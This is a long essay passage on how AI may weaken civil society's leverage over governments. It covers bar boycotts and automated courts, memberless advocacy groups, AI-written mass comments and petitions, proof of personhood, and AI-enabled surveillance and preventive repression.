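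Much depends on the rules against unauthorized practice, which reserve legal advice for licensed lawyers. These rules protect clients from bad advice and lawyers from competition. In New York, the nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train nonlawyer volunteers to advise people sued over debts. A judge allowed this in 2022, but in September 2025 an appeals court threw out the ruling and sent the case back to be decided under a less demanding free speech test. Arizona, by contrast, lets nonlawyers own law firms.

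Looser rules would help many people who now go without advice. They would also weaken the discipline that Pakistan's bar associations used, because a bar cannot expel an AI service for breaking a boycott. If a ministry licensed AI services directly, it could withdraw approval from one that helped people sue the government. An independent regulator would reduce that risk without restoring the old monopoly.

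### Courts that can work through a boycott

Automating the courts themselves would weaken a boycott more. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions. Chinese courts use AI to find similar cases and draft documents, although the country's top court said in 2022 that AI must not replace judges.

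Suppose a country's courts hear 10,000 cases a week and lawyers walk out. The backlog grows by 10,000 cases a week if nothing can proceed without them, but by only 3,000 if AI can handle the 7,000 cases that involve traffic fines, small debts and uncontested divorces. Most of the public would then barely notice the walkout. The remaining cases would include serious criminal trials, so a long boycott would mainly hurt defendants waiting in jail. With automated judges, Musharraf would also not have needed to find people willing to swear his oath.

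Political trials would still pose a problem for a government that wants convictions to look fair, because it needs someone to represent the accused. In several cases that followed the 2015 arrests, Chinese authorities replaced the lawyers families had chosen with ones the government accepted. An AI defender could do this job more cheaply and would not speak to reporters afterwards. While courts still need human lawyers every day, bar associations that want to keep their leverage could press for a right to a human lawyer of the defendant's choice in any case that could lead to prison.

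## Advocacy organizations staffed by AI instead of members

A bar association can threaten that its members will stop working. Most advocacy groups, such as those that campaign for clean air or against torture, can't make that threat. They influence governments partly through their staff, who research problems, draft bills, lobby officials and file lawsuits. They also rely on supporters, who can vote, come to meetings, pay dues and sometimes risk arrest. AI can already do much of the staff's work, but it can't vote or risk arrest as supporters do.

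AI may also give groups less reason to recruit members. A hypothetical group that pays 20 employees $100,000 each from annual dues of $50 needs 40,000 members. If AI let five people do the same work, the group would need only 10,000. It could publish as many reports as before, but a senator who ignored it would offend 30,000 fewer voters.

### Groups that stopped needing members

American advocacy groups went through a similar change long before AI. *Diminished Democracy* (2003), by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, describes a shift from groups that ordinary members ran to groups that professionals manage. In 1955, more than two dozen federations, such as the veterans' organization the American Legion, each enrolled at least 1% of American adults. They relied on dues for money and recruited through local chapters. Skocpol's *Voice and Inequality* (2004) estimates that 3% to 5% of adults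 served as officers or committee leaders in the 20 largest federations that year. These officers and leaders learned to run meetings and handle money.

From the 1960s on, foundation grants and computerized mailings let groups raise money without chapters. Congress and the courts also became more open to lobbyists and lawyers, so groups gained more by hiring them. The number of national associations grew from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990, but many of the new ones had no members. The old federations also lost younger people for a good reason, since most federations had excluded Black Americans and separated men from women.

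Skocpol illustrates the loss with two popular causes. In 1944 the American Legion drafted the G.I. Bill, which gave veterans generous benefits, and its chapters pressed liberal and conservative members of Congress to pass it. In 1993 and 1994 specialists shaped President Bill Clinton's plan for universal health insurance, but few mass organizations fought for it, and hundreds of business and professional groups helped defeat it. Helping veterans in wartime was an easier cause than health insurance in peacetime, so the comparison can't show how much the Legion's chapters mattered.

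The abortion dispute is a closer comparison because the two sides competed at the same time. Skocpol cites the sociologist John McCarthy, who found that more Americans leaned pro-choice but that the pro-life movement had disproportionate influence for its size. The movement could organize through existing churches and social networks, while its opponents relied more on direct mail.

McCarthy later questioned part of Skocpol's account. *Replacing Members with Managers?* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) counted American advocacy groups from 1965 to 1997 and found that memberless ones had not grown as a share of the total. Among peace, women's and human rights groups, they had not displaced membership groups either. New memberless groups tended to form where membership groups were already common, which suggests that the two kinds can support each other. But the study did not measure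 what members did, so a federation whose members used to meet every week and now only send a check would still count as a membership group.

The political scientist Hahrie Han compared pairs of local chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities but differed in how many people they got involved. Han told Good Authority that some chapters acted as "lone wolves", relying on legal briefs, public comments and research. Others were mobilizers, who asked large numbers of people to do small things, such as sign a petition. Organizers did this too, but also trained volunteers to lead and recruit others. AI could make lone wolves far more productive and mobilizers' emails much cheaper, but neither change would give volunteers practice in running a meeting.

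Han also ran field experiments in which organizations treated supporters more like friends, by responding to their goals and referring to a shared past and future. Supporters then became more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. An AI system could imitate some of this by remembering what thousands of volunteers care about and writing to each of them, but a volunteer who likes the AI may still not know any of the other volunteers.

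*Prisms of the People* (Han, McKenna and Oyakawa, 2021) examines how leaders of unusually successful American groups built constituencies they could count on in negotiations. An official who offers such a group a weak compromise has to consider what its members will do if the leaders refuse. If the group instead consists of five employees and a lot of software, the official knows it has no members to mobilize.

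### Why letters used to count

Officials have long treated letters as a sign of how people might vote, because someone who spends an hour writing about a bill probably cares about it and may remember it on election day. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how readers judge AI-assisted messages, lists three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and the sender sacrifices something. AI can weaken all three in written messages. The study's readers still formed overly positive impressions of the writers, so officials may also be slow to discount the letters they receive.

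Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that supporting a bill would anger the district, and then receives 5,000 letters opposing it. If letters take effort to write, that many might be ten times as likely when the anger is real as when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the legislator should raise the estimate to 71%. If any lobbyist can easily produce 5,000 letters, that many might be only 1.2 times as likely when the anger is real, and the estimate should rise only to 23%. The legislator would have to give just as little weight to 5,000 letters that people wrote themselves.

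Fake public comments were cheap to produce even before AI could write them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to a New York attorney general's report that Arbel (2021) covered for the Associated Press. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, to generate more than 8.5 million of them, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. One college student used a script to submit about seven million opposing the repeal. The FCC repealed the rules that December.

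Investigators could spot much of this because only 6% of the comments were unique. Language models remove that clue because they can word each comment differently. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write letters on six issues and gave the letters to GPT-3 as examples. They then sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, each written by either a student or the model. They report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators answered the AI's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. On gun control and health policy, the response rates were almost identical.

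GPT-3 made mistakes that today's models rarely make, such as writing a letter from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. But the experiment measured replies, and a polite reply is a much smaller concession from an office than a changed vote.

### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to encourage a shift from gas heaters to electric ones, partly by charging fees on gas models. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most agenda items attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

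Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the emails came through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, he later denied using AI to write the emails. The case therefore shows that a low-cost mass email campaign can work, whether or not AI writes the messages.

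One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his staff had written. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. Even if the five were a random sample, which they probably weren't, so few replies mean the true share of unauthorized emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

People inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink said in a sponsored article that they had made a "massive difference". But Klink had a service to promote, and the board faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, and Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

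About 250 people also attended the board meeting in person or online, some on each side. If each gave up three hours, they spent 750 hours in total, compared with about 333 hours for the 20,000 emails if all were genuine and took a minute each. A board that compared the number of attendees with the number of emails, without considering the time each took, would have misjudged how strongly people felt.

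In the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten people also said that emails opposing air pollution rules had gone out in their names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had campaigned for the Southern California rules. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages.

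Officials who have had this experience will probably trust the next flood of emails less. That is a problem for any group that relies mainly on getting many people to write, even if it has never faked anything.

### Petitions and ballot initiatives

In 2023 Change.org, the largest petition website, introduced an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. American, British and Canadian users got full access 11 weeks before Australians did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups, an unusually direct test of whether AI can attract supporters.

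With the tool, the median petition grew by about 54 words, or 49%. Independent raters found the newer petitions better written and more persuasive. But petitions became more alike, and they were no more likely to reach ten signatures or get a comment. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The number of people writing petitions did not rise.

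Corpus and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The AI may have polished the wording without adding the local knowledge that makes a petition convincing. Readers may have suspected that AI was used, although the site did not disclose it. Petitioners who put in little effort may also have been less inclined to share their petitions with friends. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and ten signatures is a low threshold. The tool also used a 2023 model, but a model that writes better would not necessarily make petitioners care more.

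A ballot initiative needs many more signatures, and it can change the law. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to make initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting the text, finding likely supporters and writing a different appeal to each. Altman values initiatives as "safety valves" that let citizens force a vote on what angers them, but he fears that AI will weaken civil society and leave little time for debate.

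Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where secretive donors pay for an AI system to campaign for a ballot initiative to deport undocumented migrants. The system writes the initiative, directs volunteers to sympathetic voters and qualifies it for the ballot in days rather than the years activists once needed. Fake personas, including soldiers and worried mothers, then argue for it in thousands of online forums, and 58% of voters approve it. To prevent this, Altman proposes watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms.

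Even in this scenario, real people have to sign and vote. Election officials usually check signatures against the voter roll, and Denmark's Synthetic Party, which had a chatbot as its leader, never collected enough of them. But campaigns can often use paid workers instead of volunteers. American campaigns have long paid people to collect signatures outside supermarkets, and AI could tell those workers which supermarkets to choose. AI would therefore be most useful to a campaign with money but few committed supporters.

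### What a few people can do without members

Some kinds of pressure, such as lawsuits, don't require many people. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. His cases led the European Union's top court to strike down two transatlantic data agreements, in 2015 and 2020. Officials negotiated a replacement each time, so his victories worked much like the "speed bumps" Chilton and Versteeg describe, which slow governments down without stopping them.

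Exposing wrongdoing can do a company even more damage. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired a small team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road. The team's 2014 results led regulators to question Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

Shareholders can also have influence out of proportion to their stake. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil but won three seats on its board, because several of the largest funds voted with it. The nuns who wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to governments did not have that kind of support from large funds.

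AI would let small advocacy groups take on many more cases. A group of three could read every contract a police department signs, or check a company's pollution reports against satellite data. But they would still depend on a court, a regulator or large investors to act on what they found. Where the government controls the courts, judges can ignore even a strong lawsuit, as Chilean judges under Pinochet ignored thousands of habeas corpus petitions.

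American law also makes it hard for a group without members to sue. A group can generally sue in federal court on other people's behalf only if at least one of its members could have sued alone. In 2024 the Supreme Court added that spending its own money to oppose a policy doesn't give a group the injury it needs to sue. A group without members can still represent an injured person as a client, but it has to find someone willing to be the named plaintiff against the government.

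Expert comments on proposed regulations seem well suited to small groups, because American agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, not count them. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) examined 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency and compared each proposed legal requirement with the final version. Comments did not work like votes, since the agency revised 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance.

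It is less clear that they worked as evidence. The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that five or more commenters addressed and about 52% of the others, but within the same rulemaking the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. Most revisions concerned requirements nobody had commented on. Fan and Yao think the main inequality arises earlier, when people decide which of a rule's many requirements to contest. AI could help a neighborhood group make that choice, since finding the one exemption that affects the local refinery mostly takes reading.

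Opponents can also use expert-sounding comments to cause delay. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection, so 5,000 distinct objections could keep its staff busy for months, even if a machine wrote them all. In Britain, an AI service can send one person's objection to every housing project under review, according to Planning Magazine. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that American agencies use AI to group comments by issue and flag near-duplicates from a single source. Staff could then answer each argument once, no matter how many times it was sent.

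### Checking that supporters are real

Software that detects AI-written text is a poor way to restore trust in letters. Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that detectors could be nearly 90% accurate. If AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 letters an office received, a detector that was right 90% of the time on both AI and human letters would catch 900 AI letters but also flag 900 human ones. Many honest people also use AI to write, including some who struggle with the official language, and an official mainly needs to know whether a real constituent chose to send the letter.

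*DOCKET* (2026), a study of AI feedback on regulations, lists the Comment Integrity and Management Act, a bill on mass and computer-generated comments. The US House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2024, but it did not become law. The South Coast agency has considered a secure comment portal, which could make impersonation harder but would not settle how much weight each comment deserves.

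A more ambitious remedy is proof of personhood, a way for people to show online that they are real and distinct human beings. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues proposed that governments or other trusted bodies issue each person one digital credential. Cryptography would let a website confirm that a user held a credential and had not already signed the same petition, without learning the user's name. Websites could not link a person's activity on one site to their activity on another.

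The issuer still has to make sure nobody gets two credentials. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, does this by scanning people's irises. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. A government could instead issue credentials using existing identity records, but it could also refuse to give a dissident a credential.

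A perfect credential would help officials count supporters by establishing that 5,000 letters came from 5,000 different people. It would not show whether those people lived in the district unless it also contained an address. It would also do little to show how strongly they felt, because people could sell the use of their credentials or tell an AI assistant to sign every petition that matched their views.

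An organization could instead have an outsider verify its membership. Under a 2014 law, large British trade unions had to appoint an independent assurer to check their membership registers. An advocacy group could do the same voluntarily and publish how many members it has in each district and how many of them had paid dues or attended a meeting in the past year. An official would learn much more from those figures than from a large number of emails.

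Any such list could endanger the people on it. In 1956 Alabama demanded the names of the state's members of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization. The NAACP refused because members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats. The US Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 1958. Verification is safest where a group has least to fear from the government. Elsewhere, a group may do better to keep its list secret and let people choose when to come forward.

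### Data centers and the people who turn up

Opposition to the data centers that run AI has depended heavily on people showing up. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, counted 142 American groups opposing data centers in 24 states. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, although some of them may have had other problems. By October 2026, *Is the AI Backlash Becoming a New Democratic Movement?* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) had treated public opposition to AI as a possible movement.

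In the summer of 2025, residents of Tucson, Arizona, packed public meetings to object to Project Blue, a large complex they feared would strain the desert city's water and power. The city council unanimously rejected it in August. The next month, Google withdrew plans for a data center in Indianapolis shortly before a council vote, with a crowd of opponents in the chamber.

Council members could see that the residents were real people who cared enough to give up an evening. They also knew that most of the residents voted in local elections, where a few hundred votes can decide a seat. The residents' leverage came from the developers' need for land, water and permits, so it did not depend on anyone's job. AI could help such groups read a zoning application or find errors in a water forecast, and the residents could then present the results themselves.

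These groups are also a partial exception to the theory that standing organizations matter most. Many formed within weeks, without offering any benefits reserved for members. But they had advantages that opponents of repression usually lack: the danger was near their homes, it affected neighbors of different political parties, and speaking at a council meeting seldom carries much risk. A group that forms to stop one building may dissolve once the developer leaves.

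Or the developer may move the project. After losing in Tucson, Project Blue's developer pursued it on land outside the city, with a cooling system that would use much less water. Opponents then fought its electricity contract before the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. The commissioners answer to voters across the state, most of whom live far from Tucson, and they approved the contract in December 2025.

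## Repression aimed at organizations before they act

Opponents of the Tucson data center could form a group within weeks partly because the authorities let them. Many governments would rather not face such a group. They can use preventive repression, which means acting against potential opponents before they mobilize by watching them, censoring their messages, arresting organizers and closing the places where people meet. For example, police who arrest the six people planning a march may never have to confront a crowd.

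Preventive repression lowers the chance of effective resistance, one half of the deterrence condition. In the earlier example, a government would gain 10 from banning independent unions. If the police could cut the chance of resistance from 50% to 25%, the expected loss would fall from 15 to 7.5, making the ban worthwhile. The lower chance would also apply to later violations. A government may therefore prefer breaking up groups to silencing critics one at a time. For example, dissolving a union that would have marched for a jailed journalist makes it safer to jail other critics.

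A large group can also depend on a few people. If 50 organizers each bring 200 supporters, arresting the 50 may keep 10,000 people at home. The supporters still hold the same opinions, but nobody tells them when to turn out. Closing a union hall takes away the place where they could see how many others agreed with them. If they suspect there is a police informer among them, they may stop speaking frankly even if the police have arrested nobody. Rebuilding trust takes much longer than replacing a leader, which a group can do in days.

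### When both sides get better technology

Phones help activists arrange a protest and help the police find out about it. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model to work out which effect wins. A government and an opposition group each decide how hard to try without seeing what the other has chosen. The government's preventive effort is *r*, and *S(r)* is the chance that it stops the group from organizing. The group's effort is *p*, and *G(p)* is the chance that it topples the government if it does manage to organize. The government therefore falls with probability

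[1 − *S(r)*] × *G(p)*.

Better technology makes it easier for both the government and the group to act. The government also gains more from stopping the group early when it expects the group to try harder, so preventive repression always rises as technology improves. The group's effort may rise or fall, because it gains less from trying when it expects more repression.

In Dragu and Lupu's simplest example, *S(r)* = *r* and *G(p)* = *p*, and the two sides pay *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t* for their efforts, where *t* is the level of technology. The solution is *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), which gives these results:

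| Technology (*t*) | Chance of stopping the group early | Group's chance of winning if it organizes | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 19% | 18% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Advances endanger the government until *t* reaches about 0.58, after which further advances protect it. Just past that point, the group's effort is still increasing, but the government's progress outweighs it. The units of *t* have no real-world meaning, so nobody can tell which row describes a particular country.

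Preventive repression rises even if a technology helps only activists, because the government expects more trouble from them and acts sooner. The government would still prefer to block such a technology, since staying safe then takes more resources. Governments that can allow the tools they like and ban the rest are in the strongest position. Activists may gain an early advantage from a new tool, but Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, warn against drawing long-term conclusions from it, because governments that learn slowly can later commit huge resources.

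Dragu and Lupu also suggest that legal limits would have the opposite effect. A constitution or treaty that made preventive repression harder would reduce it and encourage people to organize. This implies that organizational rights need the most protection early, when a group is still recruiting and holding small meetings.

In the model, repression can frighten the opposition but never anger people into supporting it, so the model probably overestimates how well prevention works.

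Successful prevention is also hard to see in data. If no protest takes place, police shoot no protesters, and a country's human rights record may appear to improve. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, used rainfall, which affects whether people protest, to study how dissent affects repression in African provinces and American states. Where governments practiced preventive repression, dissent had no significant effect on how much they repressed in response. Counts of street clashes are therefore a poor measure of repression by governments that mostly act before protests begin.

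### What Chinese censors removed

Censorship offers a rare view of what a government considers dangerous. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded posts before censors reached them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. They analyzed a random sample of 127,283 posts. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, most of them within a day.

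The researchers then identified the event behind each of 87 sudden bursts of discussion. When an event involved protest, or people and causes that had brought out crowds before, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. For bursts about government policy and other news, the share removed was slightly lower than usual. Posts that harshly criticized the government were no more likely to be removed than others, and during protests the censors also removed posts that supported the government.

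Some of the censored material had nothing to do with opposition. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumor that iodized salt protected against radiation led to panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed much of the discussion. They also deleted praise on a local website for Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported. Chen had founded an organization with more than 400 registered members.

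These findings leave out what people were too afraid to write and what websites blocked before it appeared. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the criticism that survived was a reply to official requests for comment, so it did not show a general tolerance of critics. The data also come from before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012. According to *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, he then tightened both censorship and control of civil society.

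In 2011 people did most of this censorship by hand. Individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors, and King and colleagues thought no software could match the censors' accuracy. Language models have changed that. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive content. The system's highest priorities included labor disputes, pollution and financial fraud, all common causes of local protest. It is unclear who built the system or how widely it was used.

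### Guatemala's police files

In *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations*, Sullivan (2016) tested whether early repression works, using records that the Guatemalan National Police never expected to become public. The archive holds about ten million documents. A pilot study found more than 95% of the political material in the files of two offices, so Sullivan's team went through the more than 300,000 documents indexed under them and recorded political events by place and month for 1975 to 1985.

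Sullivan distinguished repression of organizing, such as holding secret meetings and recruiting members, from repression of open challenges, such as marches and strikes. Open challenges declined after police repressed organizing but increased after police repressed open challenges.

Police may act where they already expect trouble, so a simple comparison could mislead. Sullivan therefore looked for changes in repression that came from outside pressure, using the share of past abuses that human rights groups had documented. Guatemala's government feared losing foreign aid and adjusted its behavior when such reports appeared. Sullivan estimated that each organizing activity the police repressed led to 0.5 to 1 fewer open challenges, and that each act of repression against an open challenge led to about four more in most versions of the test.

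Sullivan acknowledges weaknesses in this method. The reports seemed to increase repression in some months and reduce it in others, for no clear reason, and human rights groups found it harder to work where repression was worst. The files also include only the organizing that police noticed. Because Guatemala was in a civil war, "organizing" included buying weapons and combat training as well as peaceful recruitment.

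Sullivan's most relevant result for AI comes from dividing municipalities by literacy, a rough sign of how well the government could operate there. In the higher-literacy half, repressing organizing reduced later challenges, and repressing open protest caused no significant backlash. In the lower-literacy half, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether repressing organizing had an effect, and repressing open protest caused a large backlash. If AI gave police in remote districts the information that only those in the capital used to have, early repression might start to work in places where it used to fail.

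The earthquake that struck Guatemala in February 1976 provides some support for this, because it damaged police infrastructure more in some places than in others. *And the Heat Goes On* (Liu and Sullivan, 2021) found that where the damage was worst, the police could no longer watch new movements, dissidents mobilized, and the police overreacted. Violence declined as the state recovered. Better surveillance may therefore go with less violence, which is one reason foreign governments may object to it less.

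### Informers and cameras

East Germany's Stasi, which had a large network of informers, shows how long the damage can last. Its district offices recruited informers with different intensity. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares neighboring counties on either side of district borders, which were otherwise much alike. Years after reunification, people in counties that had had more informers still trusted one another and public institutions less. They also earned less and were more often unemployed.

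Such distrust is especially harmful to organizations. A person who suspects a stranger at a meeting of being an informer is less likely to join a union or lend it money. However, the study measured general trust, so it cannot show how many unions or clubs never formed.

Governments can use cameras and software to watch people without making them inform on their neighbors. The political scientist Xu Xu compared digital surveillance with surveillance by people, using experiments, a national survey and a natural experiment that followed the 2015 Tianjin explosion. According to a talk summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), both kinds deterred people from taking part in politics, but digital surveillance is less intrusive and can therefore spread quickly without much resistance. People under digital surveillance might still trust their neighbors, even if they no longer trust their phones.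 That could make it easier to rebuild groups after a dictatorship ends, but it also gives people less reason to resent the surveillance while it lasts.

Digital surveillance may also change how a government treats everyone else. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who cannot tell opponents from other citizens has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example by paying for public services. A dictator who can identify the opponents can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu compared how counties changed once they had them. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, and provision of public goods fell. Officials did not choose the order at random, and counties that expected unrest may have adopted the systems earlier, so surveillance may not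 explain all of these changes.

Martin Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition more directly in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with records of almost three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the months after unrest. To test whether the technology suppressed unrest, they looked at the effect of weather, since people protest less in the rain. Fair weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more of the technology.

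Weather is a good choice because no official controls it. But governments that buy cameras may also hire more police or press local journalists to ignore protests, and either would reduce the unrest that appears in news reports. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that this spending goes with fewer reported protests, but weaker evidence that facial recognition alone is responsible.

### What AI adds

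Governments have long been able to collect more messages than they could read. In September 2025 Amnesty International reported that Pakistan's authorities could monitor at least four million mobile phones at a time. If each phone carried 50 messages a day and one officer could read 5,000 a day, reading everything would take 40,000 officers. Language models could do it for a tiny fraction of what those officers would cost.

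AI can also combine records of who contacts whom, who attends which meetings and who gives money. The combined records can reveal that a quiet member links two otherwise separate groups, and they may identify organizers before they act publicly. Sullivan's *Undermining Resistance* (2016) showed that police in Guatemala already looked for early signs of this kind and concentrated on groups with radical demands. Software could extend the search to people no officer had thought to watch.

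AI developers have caught some government users trying to do this. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to help write code and sales material for a monitoring tool. The users said it sent Chinese authorities reports on protests in Western countries about human rights in China. In October 2025 OpenAI described other accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user wanted help designing a tool to scan foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and others it considered high-risk.

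AI could also make it easier to disrupt groups from within. Secret police used to need a trained person to join a group, win its trust and spread suspicion, and each infiltrator could work on only a few groups. An AI system can maintain many false identities online at once. In April 2025, WIRED and 404 Media reported that a company called Massive Blue was selling American police departments AI personas that posed as real people online, and that its examples included a "college protester". The police departments the reporters contacted could not point to any arrests that resulted from using the personas.

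In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit accounts of operations against dissidents abroad. In one operation, people posing as American immigration officials warned a dissident in the United States about supposedly illegal statements. The user's accounts described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake profiles, so the operations were still labor-intensive. Automating more of the work would let the same staff harass many more people.

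Developers report only on the users they catch. A government can run an open model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see how the government uses it. OpenAI noted that the protest-monitoring tool seemed to rely on another company's model. The reports also often describe plans and sales pitches, which may exaggerate what a system can do.

Democracies use these tools too. In spring 2025 the State Department reportedly began using AI to review student visa holders' social media posts. That August, Amnesty International reviewed American government records and warned that software from Palantir and Babel Street could help the authorities track migrants and foreign students who joined pro-Palestinian protests. In October three unions, including the United Auto Workers, sued over the monitoring of noncitizens' posts. They said members had become afraid to express their views online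 or associate publicly with the union, which would mean the monitoring weakened the unions without any action against them.

Police can use cameras to stop people on the way to a protest as well as to identify them afterwards. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Some people said that officers in the Moscow metro had detained them before they could protest.

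### False alarms and hidden opinions

Searching for organizers means looking for a few people in a large population. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 5,000 of whom are organizers, and software correctly classifies 99% of organizers and 99% of everyone else. It would find 4,950 of the organizers but also flag about 500,000 other people, so only about one in 100 flagged people would be an organizer.

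An honest court could not accept such evidence, but a ruler might find it good enough. Police could not arrest half a million people, but they could question them, deny them passports or let them know they were being watched. Many would then avoid politics, which suits the ruler, though others would resent being punished for something they had never done. Software that checked several kinds of records might also make fewer errors than in this example, so today's error rate may not protect people for long.

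Repression also misleads rulers, because the more people fear punishment, the less their praise shows what they think. Political scientists call this a dictator's dilemma. Dragu and Lupu give the example of Chile's Augusto Pinochet, who was confident of winning a 1988 referendum on extending his rule but lost. After 15 years of repression, he had few ways of knowing how many Chileans supported him.

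Surveillance may ease this problem by revealing what people say in private, but only while they think their conversations are private. Once they know that software reads everything, they may praise the ruler even in messages to their families, and a system that learned from those messages would overestimate their loyalty. Shopping and travel habits are harder to fake, but they reveal less about people's politics. King and colleagues' findings suggest a different solution, which is to let people complain individually but stop them from acting together.

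Good information doesn't guarantee a government's survival, either. Stasi reports described growing discontent in 1989, but the East German government still fell that year. A ruler can know that people are angry and still be unwilling to change the policies that anger them.

### Backlash and protests without organizers

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify attendees. On 28 June more than 100,000 people marched through Budapest anyway, far more than in earlier years. Police said they would not penalize participants, but the organizers were still easy to single out, and prosecutors later charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, over his role in organizing the march.

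China had extensive surveillance in November 2022, when a fire in Urumqi killed ten people and protests against COVID restrictions spread to many cities. Nobody had planned the protests, so there were no organizers to arrest in advance. Police traced many participants afterwards, partly through their phones. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but the protests left no lasting organization in China that could defend those participants. When a government represses organizations before they act, people may still be able to win a concession through sudden protests but struggle to protect anything over time.

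Surveillance may also become less effective as people get used to it. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring in China encourages routine obedience at first, but that people later adjust their estimate of the risk. Someone who breaks small rules for a year without punishment may conclude that nobody is watching. AI could slow this adjustment by making it practical to respond to each small violation, although a government that punished everything would make many enemies.

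Some rulers tolerate opposition because they can't suppress all of it. In the model in *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush 2019), rulers who can fully prevent political action do so, while those with moderate capacity may allow open competition. If that is right, AI would be most dangerous to groups in countries where the government is only moderately repressive today. Groups there have legal offices and publicly known members, which a more capable government could easily find.

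### The secret police as a danger to the ruler

A ruler cannot watch everyone personally, and the people who do the watching have their own interests. In the model Dragu and Przeworski (2018) present in *Preventive Repression*, a security agency can exploit its position by demanding political influence, which reduces what the ruler gains from power, or by enriching itself through corruption, which does not directly harm the ruler. Even so, the ruler in the model was more likely to survive when the agency could seek only political influence, because opportunities for corruption distorted the agency's incentives to prevent threats.

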